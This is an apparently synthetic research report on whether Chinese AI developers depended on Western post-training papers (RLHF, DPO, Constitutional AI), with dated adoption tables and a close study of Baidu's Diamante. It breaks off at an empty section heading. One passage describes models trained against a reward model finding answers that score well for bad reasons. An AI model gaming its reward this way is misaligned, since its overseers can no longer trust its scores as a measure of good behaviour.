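# Whether Chinese developers would have independently invented the post-training stack

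## The question and the training methods it concerns

Post-training is the stage of building a language model that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Before this stage, the model is called a base model and only continues whatever a user types. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, refuses some requests and works through problems at length. Western institutions, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first published most of the methods. Chinese companies now use similar methods, and some of their chatbots, including DeepSeek's and Baidu's, refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. How much those companies needed the Western papers matters to researchers who are still deciding how much to publish.

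### The objection and the reply

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the field's methods are dual-use. The methods fit a model to the intentions and values somebody specifies, whoever that somebody is. A developer who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can use the same steps to train it to withhold information about a historical event. Ball and Hackemann count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. Much of their evidence comes from China, but they also cite state efforts in Russia, Iran and Vietnam, and Elon Musk's changes to his own company's model, Grok. In *The other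 side of AI safety*, an article from Ball's university, LMU Munich, Hackemann says that authoritarian regimes already use AI to manipulate facts.

Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* makes a blunter claim, that "All AI alignment is censorship", and points to DeepSeek's refusals as a reminder that state-influenced censorship has arrived. This definition covers refusing to explain how to make nerve gas as well as refusing to discuss Tiananmen, so it gives little help in deciding which papers to worry about.

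Developers of these methods recognized early that people could use them for censorship. Bai, Jones and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also reported that shifting the balance of training between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce either a model that avoids sensitive subjects almost entirely or one that nearly always engages with them. Yet they urged laboratories to share alignment data, arguing that the concern about harm that applies to sharing language models does not apply to sharing such data. These positions are in tension, because Anthropic's comparisons would show a censor what a working dataset looks like, even though they would teach him nothing about Tiananmen.

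The common reply to the objection is that Chinese developers would have found the methods anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list independent discovery among the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Christiano (2023), who led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, applies the argument to post-training in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He was answering a different objection, that the work had sped up AI in general. He thought it increasingly certain over time that someone would have done it, and unrealistic to hope that the method would go unused because nobody had thought of it. His argument concerns AI developers at large, and applying it to China requires some further evidence.

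Ball and Hackemann do not discuss this reply. They respond to the views that alignment research should stop altogether and that the risk is exaggerated. They want audits, competition among models and more candour from researchers about misuse, not a halt to the research. The reply matters most to a reader who goes further and concludes that laboratories should have kept the methods to themselves.

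### The layers of the stack

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates what post-training changes by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences, including the dates of Bush's two terms.

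The first layer is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants, and continues training the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), now on these answers. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. But the model sees only answers to imitate, with no indication of what makes another answer worse. In September 2021, Google researchers published FLAN, an influential demonstration that fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions made it better at tasks it had not been trained on.

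Preference training supplies the missing comparison. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single score s, to agree with their choices. For each pair it minimises the loss

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The σ term is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the answer that the person did in fact prefer. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Only differences count, so a score has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the approach in June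 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and video games.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in July 2017. The quantity to maximise, averaged over many prompts and answers, is

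s(answer) − β log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)],

where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drift, and β sets its weight. It is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues measured the effect. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and graded it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training pulled ahead.

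PPO also removes the incentive to change a probability beyond a set limit within an update (20 percent, in Anthropic's case). GRPO, a later variant from DeepSeek, drops the second network that PPO needs to predict future reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 combined supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO in the sequence that became standard.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2023, reaches a similar end by a shortcut. The objective above has a known best solution: the model that multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(s/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this means that an answer's score equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains can go straight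 into the pairwise loss:

−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

The developer still needs the pairs and a copy of the starting model, but no longer needs a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which can be unstable.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, the developer writes a set of principles, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them, and fine-tunes the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training for harmlessness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, is a similar method that trains a model to reason over a written policy before answering. Ball and Hackemann consider such methods especially easy to adapt for misuse, because editing the guidelines takes a provider less work than collecting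 new preferences and retraining a reward model.

Safety training mostly applies the same algorithms to different data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and to mark the more harmful of two. They then trained the model towards the less harmful reply. They found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained mainly on either one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely solved this, and the problem was less severe in larger models. InstructGPT had included no harmlessness training. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model described a few months before the Anthropic paper, had used supervised methods for safety instead of reinforcement learning.

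The newest layer, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used for tasks where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, and it receives a reward if the result is correct or the code passes a unit test. This method doesn't need a reward model to predict what people would like. The name comes from the paper on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published in November 2024.

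| Layer | First major publication | Date | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on instructions | FLAN | September 2021 | Google |
| Reward model from human comparisons | *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| PPO | PPO paper | July 2017 | OpenAI |
| Fine-tuning, reward model and PPO combined | InstructGPT | March 2022 | OpenAI |
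| Safety training with RLHF | Bai and colleagues | April 2022 | Anthropic |
| Constitutional AI | Constitutional AI paper | December 2022 | Anthropic |
| DPO | DPO paper | May 2023 | Stanford University |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Allen Institute for AI |

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a method's beginning. Fine-tuning on labelled examples is older than FLAN, and Salesforce researchers were using unit tests as a reward for code models in 2022. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) places the advent of RLHF in 2021, four years after the paper in the table. Estimates of how quickly Chinese developers followed will therefore vary widely with the starting point chosen. The table also leaves out everyone who was close to a method but published second or not at all.

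### Who counts as Western, and who as Chinese

All the institutions in the last column are American except DeepMind, which is based in London and belongs to Google. This report uses "Western" and "Chinese" to describe the institution that led a piece of work, regardless of its researchers' nationalities.

This report sorts papers by institution rather than nationality because an institution such as OpenAI can decide to withhold its research, but American researchers as a group cannot. Papers also list their authors' affiliations but not their nationalities, so sorting by nationality would mean guessing from surnames, which would misclassify many people.

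Labelling work as Western or Chinese by the institution that produced it still misleads in two ways. If a researcher who grew up and studied in Beijing joins a Californian laboratory, her work there counts as Western, although she might have done the same work in China if that laboratory had not existed. This makes Chinese talent look scarcer than it is. If she later moves to a company in Hangzhou, her next paper counts as Chinese, including anything in it that she learned in California, which makes Chinese institutions look more independent than they are. It is hard to say which error is larger.

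Some work fits neither label well. Tie's survey counts as Chinese because it lists Huazhong University of Science and Technology first and its corresponding author is based there, but its other affiliations include the University of Illinois and LinkedIn. Microsoft's long-running research laboratory in Beijing counts as Western because of its owner, though it is Chinese by almost any other test. Such cases matter little when counting papers, but they matter more for a claim that two groups reached an idea independently, because one shared co-author may make that claim false.

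### From "whether" to "how much later"

"Would Chinese developers have invented these methods?" is a poor question without a time limit, because the answer is almost always yes. For example, comparing two answers is an obvious way to collect opinions, and the pairwise loss rests on a statistical model from 1952. A discovery three months later and one ten years later would both count as a yes, but they would justify quite different decisions about publishing.

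In the discussion that followed his post, Christiano rejected a simple reading of his own side's argument, that his work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. He replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and he thought this was the main effect of most science and engineering. His wild guess, as he described it, was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

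The quantity to estimate is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a developer would have had a working method if others had not published given papers. The word "working" matters because even OpenAI, which had the people best placed to carry out RLHF for language models, took two years to get from the idea to a working method. It had both the idea and the people by mid-2017, but a first prototype, on an older kind of network, did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team formed in 2018, had to build much of its own infrastructure, and finished its first project in 2019.

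A delay also depends on what is missing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a parallel from the release of model weights: American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. For post-training methods, there are three cases to distinguish.

Suppose first that Western laboratories had kept releasing products but had not published their papers. ChatGPT still appears in November 2022. A Chinese developer learns from it that a base model can become a useful assistant. The developer can also query ChatGPT, train its own model on the answers (distillation), and try to hire someone who helped build it. But it lacks a written recipe specifying the loss, the penalty, and the data and its proportions. A laboratory could adopt this policy alone, and companies routinely treat trade secrets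 this way.

Withholding code, datasets and open model weights as well as papers would deprive Chinese developers of more than withholding papers alone. Bai and colleagues remark that experienced practitioners know many tricks for stabilizing training that they could learn only by experiment. Working code contains some of these tricks even when the accompanying paper omits them. The loss would matter, since *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese developers extensively adopted American open-source models. But this secrecy would require far more people to cooperate, because a company can close its own repositories but not those of a group at Stanford or a non-profit in Seattle.

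The remaining case is a world with no Western research or products at all. Taken literally, this removes the transformer, the Google network design that underlies nearly every current language model, and the question is then no longer about post-training. A narrower version keeps the base models and removes only Western post-training, including ChatGPT. Although nobody proposes this as a policy, it is worth considering because it matches the strict meaning of "independently" and sets an upper limit on the delay that any amount of secrecy could have caused. What Chinese developers were building before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is better evidence for this case than how fast they moved afterward, which is informative about a world where the products stay on sale.

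## Reading the gap between publication and adoption

A short gap between a method's publication and its adoption by a Chinese developer is good evidence that the developer can absorb a published idea, but very weak evidence that it could have come up with the idea itself. People who argue that withholding the papers would have achieved little usually point to how quickly Chinese developers caught up. This is the adoption lag, T₁ − T₀, where T₀ is the date a method first appeared in print and T₁ is the date a Chinese developer first reported using it. Someone deciding whether to publish needs the counterfactual delay, T₂ − T₁, where T₂ is the date the same developer would have had a working method without the paper. Nobody observes T₂, and the lag doesn't depend on it, so a lag of twelve months is compatible with a delay of three months or of ten years.

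The lag between publication and adoption carries some information. If a developer reports a method too soon after publication for anyone to have built it in that time, the developer was probably already working on it. When a paper and a famous product came out at different times, the timing of the response gives a clue about which one people were responding to.

### Four methods, dated

The last two columns below give the approximate number of months from the paper to the Chinese use and from the Western product to the Chinese use.

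| Method | First paper | First Western product | Earliest documented Chinese use | From paper | From product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | FLAN (Google), September 2021 | InstructGPT models as the default in OpenAI's paid service, January 2022 | GLM-130B (Tsinghua University), October 2022 | 13 | 8 |
| RLHF for assistants | InstructGPT (OpenAI), March 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI), November 2022 | ChatGLM-6B (Zhipu AI) and ERNIE Bot (Baidu), March 2023 | 12 | 3.5 |
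| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Claude (Anthropic), March 2023 | Qwen2 (Alibaba), July 2024 | 19 | 16 |
| DPO | Stanford University, May 2023 | Zephyr (Hugging Face), October 2023 | DeepSeek LLM (DeepSeek), January 2024 | 7 | 3 |

Most of these entries involve a judgement. Tsinghua's researchers mixed tasks phrased as instructions into GLM-130B's pre-training data, at about 5 percent of the total, instead of fine-tuning the model on instructions afterwards. A stricter reader would not count that and would date the first Chinese use to the chatbots of early 2023, which adds about five months to the lag. On the Western side, OpenAI had let customers test instruction-following models before Google published FLAN, so it is arguable whether the paper or the product came first.

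The evidence for the RLHF entry is thinner than it may appear. Baidu's launch announcement, carried by TMCnet (2023), lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and retrieval augmentation (letting the model look up documents) among the techniques behind ERNIE Bot. This shows that Baidu knew which techniques to claim, but not how much RLHF contributed or how closely Baidu's version resembled OpenAI's.

Constitutional AI raises a different problem, because developers use the name for different things. Alibaba described compiling a set of principles, having models write answers that followed or broke them, and using those answers for further training. DeepSeek's better-known use came five months later, with its V3 model of December 2024. DeepSeek used programs to check answers where it could, as in much of mathematics and coding. For open-ended questions, it adopted what it called the constitutional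 AI approach, in which V3 itself judged answers and DeepSeek used the votes as feedback. On a benchmark of preference judgements, V3 scored 87.0 when it judged once and 89.6 when DeepSeek took the majority vote of six judgements, slightly above the best score DeepSeek recorded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

DeepSeek credited this feedback with a marked improvement in subjective evaluations. It mentioned adding further constitutional material but did not publish any principles. Anthropic had used its principles mainly for harmlessness, whereas DeepSeek was grading the general quality of answers. If the two count as the same method, DeepSeek's own lag was two years. Otherwise, the V3 report gives little evidence of when DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI and mostly shows that its staff had read Anthropic's paper.

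Each date in the Chinese column is the latest possible one. Companies have no duty to disclose their training methods, and a laboratory may use a technique for a year before describing it, or never describe it. A wider search of Chinese-language reports might well move one of these dates earlier. Such errors make the measured lag too long, but the choice of starting date can distort it far more. Baidu's lag on RLHF grows from twelve months to five years and nine months if it is measured from the 2017 paper on simulated robots instead of InstructGPT.

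### Did the paper or the product set the pace?

RLHF is the best case for separating publication from adoption, because months passed between them. OpenAI's researchers submitted the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), on 4 March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT 271 days later, on 30 November. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, unveiled ERNIE Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, 106 days after ChatGPT's release and 377 days after the paper's submission (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*).

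For almost nine months, anyone could read the recipe, but no Chinese company announced an assistant built with it. Then, within fifteen weeks of ChatGPT's release, Zhipu AI and Baidu both did so in the same week. This suggests that ChatGPT's release, more than the recipe's publication, determined when Chinese companies acted, and contemporary accounts support this. Reuters' *China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) attributes a frenzied rush among Chinese companies to ChatGPT's popularity. In The China Project's *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*, Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo said that Baidu had not expected ChatGPT and so raced to catch up.

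A before-and-after comparison of this kind is open to several other explanations, however.

Chinese companies may have had weak base models, but that would explain poor me-too products better than late ones. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time, and still 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples. Tsinghua had a model with 130 billion parameters by 2022, and Baidu had been developing its ERNIE models since 2019. Post-training should have improved even a mediocre base model enough to make it worth announcing, though the result might still have looked poor beside ChatGPT. According to Taylor, ERNIE Bot disappointed investors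 enough to wipe $3 billion off Baidu's value.

OpenAI also had data that Baidu lacked, which the comparison of sizes doesn't show. OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT on requests from its own customers. Baidu had no comparable service in 2022, and Li said at the launch that he was counting on user feedback to improve the model.

Compute is a poor explanation for the timing. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for its largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3, so a company with enough compute to train the base model had enough for the rest. The chatbots also arrived after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and made them harder for Chinese companies to buy. Companies may have moved chips from other projects to chatbots, but if so, ChatGPT was presumably the reason.

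Regulation did cause a delay in 2023. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot only to invited users in March. The general public got access on 31 August, according to DW's *China: Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots*, about two weeks after China's rules on generative AI services took effect. Measured to public release, the lag is eighteen months from the paper and nine from ChatGPT, and more than five of those months came after Baidu had a model to show. It is harder to blame regulation for the companies' silence in 2022, because the rules were getting stricter when they finally acted. Perhaps managers had thought a conversational model was a political risk with no obvious reward, and saw the reward only after ChatGPT. Regulation would then be part of the reason the paper alone prompted so little.

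Unreported internal work is the explanation I find hardest to dismiss on this evidence.

Haifeng Wang, Baidu's chief technology officer, called ERNIE Bot the culmination of years of research. Baidu had an interest in saying so, but it did have an in-house dialogue model, PLATO, and in August 2022 it had published Diamante, a chatbot that learned partly from human preferences. By early February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Baidu was telling the press that its own chatbot was nearly complete, which would be remarkably fast for a team starting from nothing.

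Other evidence suggests that Baidu was rushing. *Countdown to ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that employees were uneasy about the rush and that some were selling their shares before the launch. It also quotes a Chinese commentator who could not imagine that Baidu had secretly had something more powerful than ChatGPT all along. Baidu is therefore unlikely to have been holding back a finished product, but all the evidence is consistent with a research group having a half-working prototype.

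ChatGPT probably determined when Baidu launched, but that is weak evidence that the papers mattered little, because the InstructGPT recipe was already in print when Baidu did its hurried work. OpenAI took nearly five years to get from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT, while Baidu's final push took a few months. Baidu's own earlier research, the published recipe and the knowledge that such a system could be built must all have saved it time. Had OpenAI released ChatGPT without publishing the paper, the rush would have begun on the same day and taken longer, though the chronology doesn't show how much longer.

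Just knowing that something can be done may help developers a good deal. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compares this to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories put in the effort to follow once one has succeeded. Its examples include a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. DeepSeek's R1 similarly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, by about four months.

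But the other rows of the table don't fit a general rule that laboratories adopt a method sooner when it is associated with a well-known product. DPO had no product known outside the field, and DeepSeek reported using it seven months after the paper. Constitutional AI was associated with Claude, a prominent product, and took nineteen months. The gap more likely depended on how much each method offered a laboratory that was already post-training its models. DPO made training simpler and came with public code. Constitutional AI saved money on human labels, which mattered less to a company that could afford them. By 2023 Chinese laboratories also had working pipelines to which they could add a new loss function, which they had lacked in March 2022. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only four methods.

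### Longer records of who followed whom

Two studies have measured the lag across AI research as a whole by counting keywords in papers. Their results give a sense of whether a one-year lag is unusual.

*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) uses Scopus, a database of abstracts, to measure China's lag behind the United States on 64 AI terms. For each term and year, the lag is the time China took to match the number of papers the United States published that year. For example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987. China first reached that number in 1993, when it published 220, so the lag for 1987 was six years. Averaged over terms, the lag shrank by about 0.6 years per calendar year and reached zero around the middle of 2011.

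This measures volume, and a country can close the gap just by publishing more. Ish and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of topics, and found that China's mix in the 2000s looked more like the American mix of the 1990s than that of the 2000s. They acknowledge that they chose the terms by hand from current software documentation and American-led conferences, had no citation data with which to judge quality, and counted only papers in English. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 Chinese papers in Scopus, while the equivalent search of a Chinese database found 10,733. The average is also biased because it leaves out any term on which China had not yet caught up. For recent years, that removes the topics with the longest lags.

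Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the keywords of papers whose authors were all in China with those of papers whose authors were all in the United States, drawing on about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They matched each American year to the Chinese year with the greatest keyword overlap, measured as a share of all the keywords in both sets. American papers from 2007 most resembled Chinese papers from 2016, a lag of nine years and the longest they found. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000 to 2009 and was five years for 2010, one year for 2015 and zero for 2018.

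Part of that decline comes from the cut-off in the data. The papers stop in 2019, so the method could not have found a lag longer than one year for 2018 or four years for 2015. For 2010 it could have found a lag of up to nine years and found five, so the cut-off does not fully explain the fall from the 2007 peak. We can be much less confident that the lag disappeared in 2018. The earlier study put the disappearance in 2011, and the seven-year difference shows roughly how much the result depends on the method.

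Even if the lag did vanish, that would not show that Chinese researchers were working independently. Min and colleagues suggest that China may now be on an independent trajectory, but they also credit its rapid rise to open access to papers and algorithms and to researchers who studied abroad. An annual measure would show no lag for researchers who read every new American preprint within a week, or for researchers who reached the same topics without reading any. The two groups would respond very differently if American laboratories stopped publishing. Both studies also end before InstructGPT, and a keyword such as "reinforcement learning" covers work on both robots and chatbots. The studies make a twelve-month lag in 2022 look unsurprising, but they offer little other evidence about post-training.

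### Capability gaps measure something else

More familiar figures compare the capabilities of models, not how long developers take to adopt a method. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

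Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, but OpenAI has released open weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

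None of these numbers measures how long a Chinese laboratory needs to learn a method. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Two laboratories that used the same methods but had such different budgets would produce models of different quality. Even a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would need a new training run, which the essay supposes might take three months. A gap of three or four months could therefore exist between laboratories that know the same methods.

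DeepSeek reported using constitutional AI feedback two years after Anthropic published the method, yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 88.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

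## Looking for independent work before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that a chatbot trained on human preferences could win a mass audience, so a Chinese group working on one had no famous product to imitate. But the group could still read OpenAI's papers, so an early date alone doesn't show that its work was independent.

Two Chinese papers from 2022 describe methods that closely resemble Western post-training methods. ZeroPrompt, which Recurrent AI published in January, resembles instruction tuning, and Diamante, which Baidu published in August, resembles RLHF.

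### A procedure for judging independence

Three checks help to decide how much a paper owes to earlier work.

1. Which ingredients were already in print? A group that uses a published idea may have thought of it separately, but the paper is then poor evidence that it did.
2. What does the paper cite? A citation proves that the researchers knew a work by the time they wrote up their own. It doesn't prove that they got the idea there, and a missing citation proves even less.
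3. What is missing, compared with the Western method? The group may never have thought of the missing part, or it may have read about it and decided against it. The citations often settle which.

A component counts as independent here if a Chinese group used it before anyone else had published it, or so soon afterwards that the group must already have been working on it. The two teams must also have no co-author in common. This standard will reject some real cases, because researchers who reach an idea alone usually find and cite the related literature before they publish.

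### Diamante

Baidu's chatbot PLATO-XL had 11 billion parameters and was trained on Chinese social media comments. Its replies were coherent but not very engaging. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao et al., 2022) offers two explanations: public comment threads differ from private conversation, and the reply with the highest probability under the model is not always the one a person would prefer.

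Baidu therefore recruited annotators to write conversations with PLATO-XL's help. An annotator wrote an opening line, such as a question about a cat that sheds its fur in spring. PLATO-XL produced seven candidate replies, and the annotator selected one, revised one or wrote a new one. The conversation continued this way for at least seven rounds. The finished dataset had 6,838 dialogues and 98,115 utterances. Annotators accepted a candidate unchanged 18 percent of the time, revised one 41 percent of the time and wrote a new reply the other 41 percent.

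This procedure gave Baidu preference data almost for free. Each final reply came with at least six candidates that the annotator had passed over, so Baidu didn't have to pay anyone separately to compare answers.

The training used both kinds of information. Let c be the conversation so far, h the annotator's final reply, m one of PLATO-XL's candidates and r a reply drawn at random from the dataset. The model generates text and also outputs a score s for any reply. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

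L = L_generation + L_preference

L_generation = −log p(h | c)

L_preference = −⅓ [log σ(s(c,h) − s(c,m)) + log σ(s(c,h) − s(c,r)) + log σ(s(c,m) − s(c,r))]

The generation loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the annotator's reply. The preference loss applies the pairwise formula of an RLHF reward model three times, to teach the ranking h over m over r. If all three replies get the same score, the preference loss is 0.69. If h, m and r score 2, 1 and 0, it falls to 0.25, and if the model swaps the top two, it is 0.58. Only the comparison of h with m records an annotator's choice, while the other two rest on the assumption that a random reply is usually worse.

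When a user writes something, the trained model generates several candidate replies, scores them and returns the one with the highest score.

To test the result, Lu and colleagues had each version of the model talk to itself, then asked crowdworkers to rate the conversations from 0 to 2. On engagingness, which meant willingness to have a long conversation with the speaker, the original PLATO-XL scored 1.240. Fine-tuning on the new dialogues raised this to 1.600, and joint training with the preference score raised it to 1.860, so more than half of the gain came from supervised data alone. Safety ratings rose in the same order, from 1.788 to 1.908 to 1.988.

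The test was small, with 50 conversations per version, so the last step from 1.600 to 1.860 amounts to 13 rating points in total, and the raters agreed only moderately. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the version without joint training neither learned a preference score nor used one to choose its reply. Much of the benefit may have come from using the score to choose replies. When ranking the annotator's reply against the seven candidates, the jointly trained model put the annotator's reply first 54 percent of the time. The other version, which ranked replies by probability, did so 11 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected by chance.

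The score on that ranking test is somewhat inflated. In 82 percent of cases, a person had written at least part of the preferred reply, while PLATO-XL had generated all the rejected ones. A model could therefore score well by learning to tell human prose from machine prose, which would help it less when choosing among its own replies.

### How close Baidu was to RLHF

The main components of Diamante had been published by early 2022. Meta's Blender chatbot was trained on annotated conversations. Google's LaMDA used a single model to write replies and rate them, and filtered out candidates with poor ratings. The pairwise loss had been public since the 2017 work on simulated robots.

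Lu and colleagues acknowledged these influences. They named LaMDA as similar work and explained how Diamante differed. Diamante learned to generate and judge replies at the same time, rather than in sequence as LaMDA did, to avoid forgetting the earlier skill. It used annotators' overall choices instead of the separate ratings LaMDA needed for qualities such as safety and interestingness. It also ranked replies against each other, while LaMDA made yes-or-no judgements. To support ranking, they cited evidence from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had published in December 2021.

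So an alignment paper influenced the loss function of a Chinese chatbot within nine months. Critics of publication worry about this kind of transfer, but without this one paper Baidu would probably have been delayed only briefly. It could have used LaMDA's kind of judgement instead. Baidu is also a search company, and search engines have long used pairwise losses to rank results, so its engineers would very likely have thought of ranking replies anyway.

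Diamante did not use reinforcement learning. Its preference score influenced which reply the user saw, and the shared network learned from both losses, but Baidu never trained the generator to produce replies that would score highly. Lu and colleagues knew about this method. They cited InstructGPT and Anthropic's RLHF paper of April 2022, described how such work optimises a model against a learned reward, and warned about over-optimisation and an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks.

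Baidu's earlier research suggests where this caution came from. Four of Diamante's six authors had already applied reinforcement learning to dialogue three years before. Bao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Know More about Each Other*, had two copies of a model introduce themselves to each other from short written profiles. One part of the model, the strategy, chose which fact to mention next, and another part, the decoder, put the fact into words. Each complete conversation τ earned a reward R(τ) for covering many facts, for not repeating them and for coherence. The update to the strategy was

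Σ ∇ log p(fact | conversation so far) × (R(τ) − b),

where b is the average reward over 16 sampled conversations. Choices in a better-than-average conversation became more likely and those in a worse one less likely. The reward involved no learned human preferences: keyword matching measured which facts had come up, and a neural network estimated coherence.

Bao and colleagues kept the decoder fixed throughout, because other researchers had found that reinforcement learning could spoil its language. They also had some evidence of their own, from testing an older method that applied reinforcement learning to the generator itself, rebuilt on the best existing model for the task. On a measure of how well the conversations conveyed the speakers' facts, it scored 0.094, compared with 0.169 for the existing model alone and 0.205 for their own approach. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the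 older method, which pursued different rewards, but the results were still a good reason to keep reinforcement learning away from the decoder.

| Component | Bao and colleagues, Baidu, 2019 | Diamante, Baidu, 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score learned from human preferences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Only for choosing facts | No | Yes |
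| Generator trained against the score | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty for drift from the starting model | No | No | Yes |

Diamante was not independent work, since every component it shares with InstructGPT was already public and its authors had read the InstructGPT paper. It is better evidence of how much of the post-training stack Baidu still had to develop. By August 2022 the company had annotators, preference data, a learned score and researchers who knew policy gradients. Haifeng Wang, the chief technology officer, was one of Diamante's authors, so the work was known at the top of the company. The fine-tuning ran on eight A100 chips, a modest amount of hardware.

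The remaining step was to train the generator against the score without ruining its language. OpenAI had published a remedy, the penalty for drift, that Baidu could read about. Without the Western papers, Baidu would have faced a problem that its researchers had avoided in 2019, and neither of the two Baidu papers contains an attempt to solve it. Perhaps they would have found a similar penalty quickly once a chatbot became urgent. Or they might have kept ranking candidates, which avoids the problem but takes more computation per answer, because the model has to write several replies to deliver one.

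Diamante also differed from ChatGPT in what it could do. It was a chit-chat system, and the utterances in its training data were very short. Its high ratings for casual conversation are little evidence of whether the same recipe would produce a model that can summarise a contract or write code.

### ZeroPrompt

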